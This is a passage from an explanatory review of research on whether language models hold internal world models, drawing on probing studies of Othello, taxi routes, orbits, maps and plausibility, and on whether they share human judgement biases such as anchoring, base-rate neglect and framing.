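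The team then changed the network's activations in 1,000 positions until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. If the network was using this internal board, it should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, its new predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The intervention worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so the network was probably not relying on similar games from its training data.

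Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why linear probes for disc colour had failed. The network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so the same pattern of activations means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time, and adding a single vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

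Garg's baselines support this account. A program that records who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80% of the colours right, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe. When the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the baseline is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, so the network does compute the flips.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan, a harder world to model than an Othello board. Each ride was written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns ("N NW NE"). The networks' predicted next turns were almost always legal. The team then drew the street map implied by a network's routes, using real streets wherever the routes allowed. The map was a tangle that included streets with physically impossible orientations.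 Occasional mistakes by a network with a good map can't account for this, because when the team added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

However, a driver with a perfect map will also give nonsensical directions if he loses track of where he is. *World Modeling in Transformers* points out that a map drawn from a network's outputs doesn't show whether the network's internal map is wrong or the network has lost its place on an accurate one. This 2026 re-analysis examined the inside of the network trained on random walks through the city, found a "highly faithful internal map", and used interventions to show that the network uses it to navigate. The errors seem to come from how the network locates itself on the map or how it finds its way from there.

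Some of the original trouble may also have come from the size and shape of the networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making a network deeper, up to 48 layers, improved its performance substantially, while making it wider hardly helped. This makes sense, since keeping track of a taxi takes many sequential steps. The paper also uses modified test journeys, none of which required longer planning than the training journeys, because a network that fails to plan may produce strange turns even if its map is accurate.

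The result on orbits has held up better so far. A later paper by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network on 10 million sequences of planetary motion. It predicted where planets would go next with high accuracy. The question was whether it had also picked up what makes them go there, which is Newton's law of gravitation:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers tested whether the network's predictions of motion relied on Newton's mechanics by training it a little further to predict the force on a planet. In Newton's law of gravitation, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the force $F$ between two bodies grows with their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and falls with the square of the distance $r$ between them ($G$ is a constant). If the network already relied on Newton's mechanics, learning to predict the force should have been easy. Instead, its predictions implied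 a nonsensical force law, and a different one for each subset of the data.

This is less strange than it sounds, since Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force. On Andreas's scale, the network worked well as an orrery but poorly as a simulator.

### A patchwork of task shortcuts

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* concludes that the orbit network learned "piecemeal heuristics", which we have been calling task shortcuts. On this reading, a network may contain many narrow rules, each of which works on some inputs, rather than one general model or a store of memorised answers. Such a network will do well on familiar cases and fail abruptly just outside them. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives the example of a pre-LLM system that played the video game Breakout skilfully until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels.

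LLMs have shown similar failures. *Large Language Models*, a review for economists by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), describes a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often online. Other models could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote a poem that broke it. The review calls the evidence that LLMs have learned world models "at best mixed". However, two of its three authors also worked on the taxi study, and several of its examples come from older models.

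A patchwork of rules and a world model can also be the same thing described at different levels of detail. Researchers who later tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT came to suspect that it computes the board using many independent rules, each covering a small area. If so, the rules still add up to an accurate board, and the network still uses it. But its predictions don't always seem to depend on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appears. Simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Yet when they altered the internal board late in the game, the predictions still changed to match. So it is often more useful to ask how much the rules cover, and whether they feed into a shared representation, than whether a network has rules or a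 model.

Task shortcuts are also different from human heuristics. The students in Memphis who overestimated Atlanta's population probably relied on how familiar the name was, a shortcut people use in many kinds of judgement. But people who can convert temperatures with (9/5)x + 32 can also compute (7/5)x + 31, so a shortcut that works only for the first formula is not a human heuristic. Finding many task shortcuts in a network is therefore not evidence that it judges as people do.

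Researchers trained the networks for Othello, taxis and orbits from scratch on moves, turns and positions, not on natural language, so we can draw only limited conclusions about LLMs from them. Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict the next token can be enough to produce an internal model of a small world, given millions of sequences that completely determine its state. English sentences determine the state of the world far less completely. The failures don't carry over directly to LLMs either, because an LLM's training text states Newton's law in thousands of textbooks, while the orbit network was trained only on the motion. The orbit network does show that a network can predict very accurately without recovering the compact law behind its data.

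### Maps and dates inside models trained on text

The most literal search for a world model in LLMs was Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Meta's Llama-2 base models and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. The table compares their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, with the baselines that Garg later calculated from the letters in the names.

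| Places | Number of names | Probe ($R^2$) | Floor from the name alone ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Place names alone predict location surprisingly well, but linear probes do much better for the world and the United States. For New York, the probes show no real sign of a map beyond clues in the names, such as boroughs and street numbers. Linear probes also recovered dates, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 for the year a historical figure died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

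Gurnee and Tegmark point out that Llama-2 might represent only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn where each country is from the coordinates used to fit it, and the map would be in the probe, not the model. To test this, they left whole countries out of the fitting data, one at a time. For a place in a missing country, about 16% of other places had predicted positions closer to its true location than its own prediction was, compared with 7% when no country was left out and 50% by chance. The probes tended to get a missing country's position right relative to other countries but wrong in absolute terms, much as Louwerse and Zwaan's newspaper maps had the right shape but didn't show which way was north. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the geography is in the model and that the probe only memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. It doesn't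 rule out that the model represents nested regions in a way that happens to work like a map.

There is less evidence that the model uses the map. "Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports single neurons that track location or date fairly well on their own. It also describes some interventions on such neurons, but these were less thorough than the Othello experiments. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown the map to be part of a larger causal model.

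The calendar inside newer models looks less like a ruler and more like human memory. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 were. In most of the models, the best guide to the ratings was a formula in which years bunch together as they get further from a reference year $R$, which they set at 2025. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of it, the distance is

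$$d(i,j) = \big|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\big|$$

On a base-10 logarithmic scale of distance from 2025, the years 1925 and 2015 are 1 unit apart, while 1835 and 1925 are only 0.28 apart. People judge many quantities, including weights and numbers, on a logarithmic scale, which psychologists call the Weber-Fechner law. The pattern was clearer in larger language models, and the activations of some neurons also followed it.

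The study attributes the pattern partly to the training text, because separate programs that turn text into vectors also space the years unevenly. Those programs also learned from text, so they are somewhat indirect evidence of what the text contains. But the pattern could plausibly come from the text, since people write about recent years in much more detail than distant ones.

A representation of truth may be a more important part of a world model than any map. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single direction in an LLM's activations separates true statements from false ones. Some of their tests were too easy, because the wording alone gives 97% to 99% accuracy on statements that one number is larger than another, according to Garg. But probes fitted only to those number statements were also 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where the wording gave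 49%, no better than chance. It is hard to explain this unless the activations mark both kinds of statement as true or false in a similar way.

### Cooling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday

Someone with a model of the world can tell the unusual from the impossible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 open models with up to 13 billion parameters for this ability. Their main set of sentences, taken from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), describes four kinds of event. For example, the sentences describe someone cooling a drink with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) or "with yesterday" (inconceivable). The four kinds of sentence are about equally common in text, so a model can't sort them by frequency alone.

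The method is simple. Take a pair of sentences that differ only in category, record the activations at the final full stop of each, and subtract one from the other. Averaging over $n$ such pairs gives a vector that points from one category to the other:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ might be the activations for a probable sentence and $r_i^{-}$ those for its impossible partner. In a new pair, the sentence that lies further along $\bar{v}$ counts as the probable one. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors also worked on three other sets of sentences, some of which were meant to be misleading. For example, "The laptop bought the teacher" uses the same words as a sensible sentence. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports roughly 85% accuracy even for the categories that are hardest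 to separate, such as improbable and impossible, compared with 50% for guessing.

The vectors did at least as well as the probability that the same model gave to each sentence, and sometimes far better. For example, research "funded by the microscope" sounds more like normal English than research "funded by the traveler", so the model gave it a higher probability, but the vectors still marked it as less plausible. Reporting bias may explain this difference, since the probability of a sentence reflects what people write as well as what happens. The vectors seem to reflect the event itself more closely, so earlier tests that relied on sentence probabilities may have underestimated what LLMs represent.

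Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors reflect what people think. They fitted a formula that used a sentence's position along the vectors to predict what share of people would call the event it describes possible. They took people's answers from existing studies. In one study, 100% of adults said it was possible to stay awake for five hours, 53% for five days and 5% for five years. The formula, using vectors from Google's Gemma-2-9B, predicted 94%, 67% and 25%. A formula based on sentence probabilities predicted about 60% for all three.

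The study shows that the models' activations contain enough information to predict where people will disagree. Lepori told Brown University that where people split evenly, the models also assigned a probability of roughly 50%, which slightly overstates the result. The percentages came from a formula that the researchers had fitted to people's answers about other sentences, not from asking the models for their own estimates.

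The evidence that models use these vectors is preliminary, as Lepori and colleagues say. They added vectors to the activations of two small models as the models completed sentences. Gemma-2-2B normally finished "Someone measured the furniture using a" with words such as "tape measure" and "ruler". When they pushed it towards impossible completions, it produced "telescope" and "microscope", but also "laser", even though lasers can measure furniture.

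### What things look, sound and feel like

Text is a better guide to sensation than one might expect. Writers can leave out what every reader has felt, so text should be a worse guide to sensation than to geography or plausibility. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument timbres were. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six cases. The researchers could use the models' ratings alone to recover the colour wheel and the spiral in which notes an octave apart sit close together.

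Xu, Peng and colleagues got a less favorable result with the word concepts described earlier. The models they tested agreed well with people on features such as how emotional or familiar a concept is, less well on how much it involves sight, smell and the other senses, and least well on how much it involves moving a part of the body.

The two results are compatible. Marjieh's team asked how things relate within a single sense, and people have written a great deal about which colours look alike and which notes sound alike. Xu's team asked how much each sense and each part of the body contributes to an ordinary concept, and few people write about, for example, how much their hands contribute to their idea of a teapot.

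Adding images to training helped in one study and made no clear difference in the other. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text came closer to people's ratings, particularly on features related to vision. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had also learned from images, didn't necessarily improve on visual judgements in particular, possibly because text already covers colour similarities well. Both studies used older models, and newer ones have had far more training on images.

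### Physical reasoning

We can also test for a world model from outside, by asking questions that a model can't answer from familiarity with words alone. Ivanova and colleagues built one such test, EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), in 2024. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano is now on his right. If he turns right instead, it is on his left. The two versions use nearly the same words, so a model has to match each turn with its result. The first release had 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge, and all 20 open models tested did worse than people. The models were best on social interactions and worst on physical and spatial relations, which fits the idea that text contains little physical knowledge. However, the largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, so we can infer little about today's leading systems.

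Pulleys are a harder test of the same knowledge. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave models drawings of pulley systems made in TikZ, a drawing language, and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the number of times it multiplies the force of a pull. The models' exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values. The estimates also depended on relevant features, such as the number of ropes and pulleys, and not on irrelevant ones like the thickness of the rope.

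Robertson and Wolff then paired a working system with a fake one whose parts weren't connected. The models picked the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time. But their explanations treated both systems as connected and gave a made-up reason for the choice, such as the number of supporting ropes.

Robertson and Wolff infer that the language models have an internal model of the pulleys that is disconnected from their stated reasoning. But the study looked only at outputs, so the models may instead have used a shortcut. For example, the parts of a working system have to line up, so a model might choose the tidier drawing without representing any forces. An intervention like the ones on Othello-GPT could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would change whatever in the model's internal state represents the ropes as connected, then check whether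 the model's choice changes.

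## Do language models make the same errors of judgement as people?

If LLMs take on people's misjudgements along with their knowledge, they should get the same questions wrong as people do, and in the same direction. Psychologists have been writing such questions for more than fifty years, so researchers already had plenty of tests, but they had to work out how to give them to a model and how to interpret the answers.

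### Running a psychology experiment on a model

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025; working paper, revised January 2026) uses a fairly typical method. The prompt opens with general instructions, then sets a reply format so that a program can read thousands of replies, and ends with the question in close to its original wording. The model must return its choice, its confidence from 0 to 1, a short explanation, and whether it relied more on intuition or on calculation.

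A model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities the network assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and higher settings make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Bini and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5, ask each question 100 times, and treat each run as a separate participant.

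They then classify the answers as rational, human-like or "other". The "other" category is necessary for errors that differ from the ones people make, such as a model's arithmetic mistakes.

A hundred runs are not much like a hundred people, though, because people differ in education and temperament, while the runs are all draws from one model's probabilities. If a model gives the same answer 100 times, it answers this particular wording consistently, but researchers need more questions to find out whether it would make the same error elsewhere.

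### Two worked problems

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. Someone tests positive. How likely is it that she has the disease? Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{disease}\mid +) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a test for it gives the right result 99% of the time. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 999 also test positive. So only 99 of the 1,098 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%. The tempting answer is 99%, which is the test's accuracy and ignores how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. A researcher testing a language model would score 9% as rational, 99% as human-like, and something like 40% as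 "other".

The base-rate question that Bini and colleagues use is an older one about a man called Jack, who is careful and ambitious and likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles. In one version someone drew his description at random from those of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and in the other from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. How likely is it that he is an engineer? There is no single right answer, because it depends on how much better the description fits engineers. But Bayes' rule does fix how the two answers must relate. If the description is $L$ times as common among engineers, then the odds that Jack is an engineer are

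$$L \times \frac{70}{30} \quad\text{and}\quad L \times \frac{30}{70}$$

so the odds in the first version must be 49/9, or about 5.4, times the odds in the second. With $L = 3$, the probabilities are about 88% and 56%. Someone who gives nearly the same probability both times has neglected the base rate, whatever they think of engineers.

For choices, a good example is a pair of gambles that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979:

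| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| You receive | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Sure option | Gain $500 | Lose $500 |
| Risky option | Even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing | Even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing |
| You end up with, if you play safe | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| You end up with, if you gamble | $1,000 or $2,000 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

Most people take the sure gain in the first problem and the gamble in the second. But the final outcomes are identical. For someone who starts with wealth $W$, both problems compare

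$$u(W+1500) \quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}u(W+1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(W+2000)$$

If the left side is larger, she should play safe twice, and if the right side is larger, she should gamble twice. She has no reason to switch under any utility function. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people switch because they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional dollar matters less the further it is from that point. A second $500 of gain therefore adds less than the first, which makes the sure gain attractive. A second $500 of loss also hurts less than the first, which makes the gamble attractive.

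Bini and colleagues classify answers as rational only if the model chooses the safe option in both problems, and they classify gambling in both as "other". This is stricter than expected utility theory, which allows people to enjoy risk, but the difference hardly matters here. In all 100 runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched between the safe option and the gamble as people do, even though both problems were in the same prompt. Meta's Llama 3 70B chose the safe option in both problems in every run.

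### The first tests

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 as if it were a participant in a psychology experiment. Other researchers soon did the same with its successors.

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, gave nearly identical questions to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. One question tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. It asked for a random number, then whether John, a bartender in Memphis, owned more or fewer books than that, and then for an estimate of how many he owned. When the random number had to be between 10 and 20, the average estimate was 21 books for ChatGPT and 23 for people. When it had to be between 100 and 200, the averages rose to 106 for ChatGPT and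 81 for people.

Suri and colleagues had also planned to use the best-known question in this field, about a woman called Linda. She studied philosophy, cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear protests. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? About 85% of people choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and the probability of two things together can never exceed the probability of one of them:

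$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and in early trials ChatGPT made it consistently. The day after Suri described this in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT got the question right.

The team guessed that human feedback had corrected the model. Either way, they could no longer learn much from the Linda question, so they wrote a new one about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who is reading in a café. They asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people, so it still committed the fallacy, and on this question it did so more often than people. Like people, ChatGPT also valued something it supposedly owned more than an identical thing it had just found (the endowment effect). The samples were small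 and covered only a handful of questions, but the questions were new, so ChatGPT can't simply have repeated published answers to them.

At about the same time, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that human-like intuitive errors had appeared in earlier language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. According to the summary in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), they tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time. This seems to contradict the results on the bartender and the café. Avena and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to differences in models and tasks. This is plausible, because a model can work out the answer to a reasoning puzzle step by step but can't calculate how many books a bartender in Memphis owns.

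In 2024 Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi found that LLMs often answered such questions irrationally, but that many of their mistakes differed from those people make. Some answers combined correct reasoning with a wrong conclusion, or the reverse. Scoring the answers only as right or wrong would have missed this.

### Beliefs became more rational and choices more human-like

Bini and colleagues gave 16 classic questions to 12 models. From each of the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, they tested a large model, a smaller version of it and a predecessor. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2022 and the others from 2023 and 2024, so all are now old. Ten of the questions test beliefs against the rules of probability and logic, and the other six test whether preferences lead to consistent choices.

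The table shows how often, in percent, the four large models gave human-like answers to all six preference questions and five of the ten belief questions.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preferences* | | | | |
| The same gamble as a gain and as a loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| An even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| A tiny chance of winning or losing $5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
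| A short drive to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive item | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A bet on a known or an unknown mix of balls | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 more for a day's wait, now or in a month | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| *Beliefs* | | | | |
| Linda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The next coin toss after a head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which cards to turn over to test a rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| An estimate after an irrelevant number | 0 | 57 | 0 | 100 |
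| Ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time | 49 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A zero doesn't always mean that the model was rational. On the question about the tiny chance, most answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama fell under "other", as did all of Claude's answers about the short drive. Claude 3 Opus also never gave the rational answer about Jack, and most of its wrong answers there weren't the human ones.

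Still, the two halves of the table clearly differ, and the difference grew as models improved. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across the four families, the large models gave rational answers to belief questions 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors did, and human-like answers to preference questions 27 points more often.

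The comparison between large and small models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Large models were 24 points more likely to be rational about beliefs. They were also 22 points more likely to give human-like answers about preferences, but with only six questions, this difference could be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the "smaller version" of GPT-4 was GPT-4o, which came out later and scored higher on a standard knowledge test. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made the preference answers more human-like, but they didn't test this.

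We should also be careful about calling the preference answers irrational. Someone who refuses an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 may be very cautious. The question about balls is a better test of irrationality. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the known urn both when red wins and when black wins. Strictly preferring it both times would require believing that the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones, which is impossible if it holds 100. All four models chose the known urn both times in every run.

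Nor did the large models become rational about everything that involves beliefs. Bini and colleagues showed six of the models charts of a quantity that changes at random, following the rule

$$x_t = \mu + \rho\,x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $\epsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\rho$ measures how much of each value carries over to the next. If $\mu$ is zero, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to expect more to carry over than really does, so they might say 30. The small models made this error. The large ones made good forecasts one step ahead, but they made the human error when they had to forecast five steps ahead. They also got worse at one-step forecasts when the prompt explained what kind of rule produced the numbers, whereas the same explanation has no effect on people.

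Telling a model to be rational helps only a little. Starting the prompt by asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 points on belief questions, though the evidence for the increase on belief questions is weak. Asking it to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by a similar amount on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

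Longer instructions were no better. For the three questions about gains, losses and small chances, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which didn't help. They also tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers were 29 points less common with this summary than with the simple instruction alone. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. A description of how people choose may also make a model more likely to choose like people, despite the warning.

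### Tests with thousands of questions

Sixteen questions is a small set, and most of these are famous, so two other teams built large sets of new questions by writing templates and filling in the details many times.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, produced 30,000 tests of 30 biases, set in 200 situations that a manager might face, and ran them on 20 models from 2024 or earlier. Each test has two versions, which differ in the part that should trigger the bias. For example, a marketing manager has to decide what share of a budget to spend on promotion. In one version, the prompt first asks whether she intends to spend more than 87%. The model answers the two versions separately, and in the simplest case the score is

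$$m = k\,\frac{a_1 - a_2}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers and $k$ is either 1 or −1, depending on the layout of the test. A positive score means that the answer moved as people's answers do. If a model rates a plan 3 out of 7 in the neutral version and 6 out of 7 in a version that should make people favour it, its score is 0.5.

On average, the models showed clear framing effects (0.41), anchoring (0.39) and loss aversion (0.33), but no sign of the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own tasks will take (−0.02). On two biases they went strongly against the human pattern. They preferred change to the status quo (−0.42), and they leaned towards selling losing investments and holding on to winning ones (−0.69). GPT-3.5 Turbo anchored here too (0.35), but unlike ChatGPT in the study by Suri and colleagues, it showed no endowment effect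 (−0.01). So some early results seem to carry over to new questions better than others.

Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between how capable a model was and how biased it was, but their measure of bias also picks up inconsistency, which weakens the finding. They averaged the sizes of a model's bias scores, ignoring whether each score was positive or negative. A program that picked answers at random scored 0.54, higher than any of the 20 models, because random answers differ a lot between the two versions of a test. When the signs were kept, these differences cancelled out and the program's average was zero. A more capable model could therefore be more biased but also more consistent, and the measure might not show the increase in bias.

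Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found that larger models were less biased, although the gains shrank beyond about 32 billion parameters. They tested 45 models on eight biases and collected about 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a tiny Qwen model. Models trained to reason at length before answering were noticeably less affected by how a question was framed. For example, QwQ-32B gave unbiased answers to 82% of the framing questions, compared with 60% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without that training.

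However, some of the answers that Knipper and colleagues count as biased are reasonable. In one example, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and have to say which is the therapist. They score "the one in the shirt" as biased because they consider either answer equally likely. But there is one therapist and one electrician, so the base rates are equal and the clothes are the only evidence. Electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so Bayes' rule favours the person in the shirt. Judging by appearance is base-rate neglect only when it ignores the base rates. The models did worst on this group of questions, and if many of the questions have this form, some of the models' apparently human-like errors are good judgement.

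### Wording, order and labels

Small changes to a prompt can change the result, which makes it hard to say what "the model's answer" is. Suri and colleagues first placed their bartender in Boston, and ChatGPT responded that Boston has many universities, so people there might own more books. They moved him to Memphis to avoid this. Knipper and colleagues wrote each question at five levels of detail, and at the higher levels they also told the model to be accurate and fair. The share of unbiased answers rose from 72% to 87% on questions about vivid anecdotes, such as a friend's story of an emergency landing. But it fell from 67% to 54% on questions about whether someone's behaviour reflects their character or their circumstances, perhaps because the extra detail emphasised the behaviour.

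Models may also favour an option because of its position or its letter. Malberg and colleagues reverse the order of the options in a random half of their tests, so that a preference for the first option should roughly cancel out. The prompts that Bini and colleagues publish keep the options in a fixed order, which could affect two of their six preference questions. Llama 3 70B appeared perfectly rational on the pair of gambles, but so would a model that always chose B, because the sure option is B both times. In the question about balls, all four models appeared perfectly human, but the known urn comes first both times, so always choosing the first option would produce the same result. The content of the options may well have determined these answers, but only a run with the options swapped could show it.

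Answer options can help a model solve a problem. Avena and colleagues posed most of their probability problems both as open questions and as multiple-choice questions, and the models did better on the multiple-choice versions. Having the right answer in the list may have helped them choose an approach.

Models are also easy to mislead. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's own opinion, accuracy fell by an average of 11% relative to its normal level. A flawed argument that the researchers wrote themselves lowered it by a similar amount (7%), but a wrong answer that another model had actually given lowered it by 34%. Researchers testing models for human biases therefore have to make sure that the prompt doesn't hint at the answer they expect.

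### Famous problems in disguise

All four large models answered the Linda question correctly every time. This may be because they apply the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts, or because the question is so famous. But fame doesn't guarantee a rational answer, since three of the same models answered the pair of gambles, which is also famous, as people do.

The usual remedy is to keep a problem's structure and change its story. Avena and colleagues did this in 2026 with then-current models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They report, without giving figures, that these models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. The models also solved classic probability paradoxes almost perfectly, with one exception, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the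 team disguised the paradoxes. The true effect may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise.

They also compared 50 ordinary textbook exercises with 20 counterintuitive problems that needed no harder mathematics. The models averaged 96% on the exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%, and most models did better with reasoning than without. Twenty problems are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models may already do better.

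The most revealing example is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game show contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to the last door. She should switch, because doing so wins the car two times out of three.

In the new version, the doors hide two sheep and a car. The contestant wants one particular sheep, because its billionaire owner will pay a fortune to get it back. The host doesn't know that this sheep is special. He opens a door she didn't pick, choosing at random among those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. Should she switch?

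Imagine 600 games. In 200 of them she has picked the billionaire's sheep, and the host has to show the ordinary one. In another 200 she has picked the car, and the host shows the ordinary sheep in about 100. In the last 200 she has picked the ordinary sheep herself, so he can't show it. That leaves 300 games that match what she saw, and she already has the right door in 200 of them:

$$P(\text{right door} \mid \text{ordinary sheep shown}) = \frac{200}{200+100} = \frac{2}{3}$$

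She should stay. Several models told her to switch.

This error differs from the usual human one. People new to the original problem tend to think that switching makes no difference, and many stay. The models that said "switch" had probably seen the correct solution to the original so often that they gave it where it no longer applied. A person who knew the original well might do the same, but Avena and colleagues didn't give their problems to people, so we can't tell how many would.

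## Do the biases come from language, from pretraining or from later training?

Some human-like errors could come from memory, because models' training data includes descriptions of the famous experiments and how people answered them. The wrong advice about the two sheep probably came from memory. But there are at least three other explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | How the bias would arise | What we should then see |
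|---|---|---|
| Word associations | Words used in similar contexts end up close together, and closeness stands in for probability | Simple programs that only track which words go together make the same errors |
| Imitation | People who reason in a biased way wrote the text, and a good predictor continues it as they would | Base models are biased on new problems, including ones that word associations can't explain |
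| Recall | The text describes the experiments and their results | The bias appears with the original wording and vanishes on new problems |
| Raters | People who rate answers in post-training prefer ones that sound human | Base models show little bias, and post-training adds it |

Different biases could come from different sources. Recall can't explain all of them, because ChatGPT made human-like errors on new questions about the bartender's books and the woman in the café. Malberg and colleagues also found framing and anchoring in thousands of newly written tests. Recall can also counteract a bias. Most texts about Linda explain why the popular answer is wrong, so a model that recalls them should get the question right.

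### What association leaves out

Anyone who judges probability by association alone will neglect base rates. To see why, take pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of how strongly two words go together, and apply it to a hypothesis $H$ and some evidence $E$. It can be rewritten as

$$\text{PMI}(H,E) = \log_2 \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E)}$$

The base rate, $P(H)$, has cancelled out. Bayes' rule, written in logarithms, puts it back:

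$$\log_2 P(H\mid E) = \text{PMI}(H,E) + \log_2 P(H)$$

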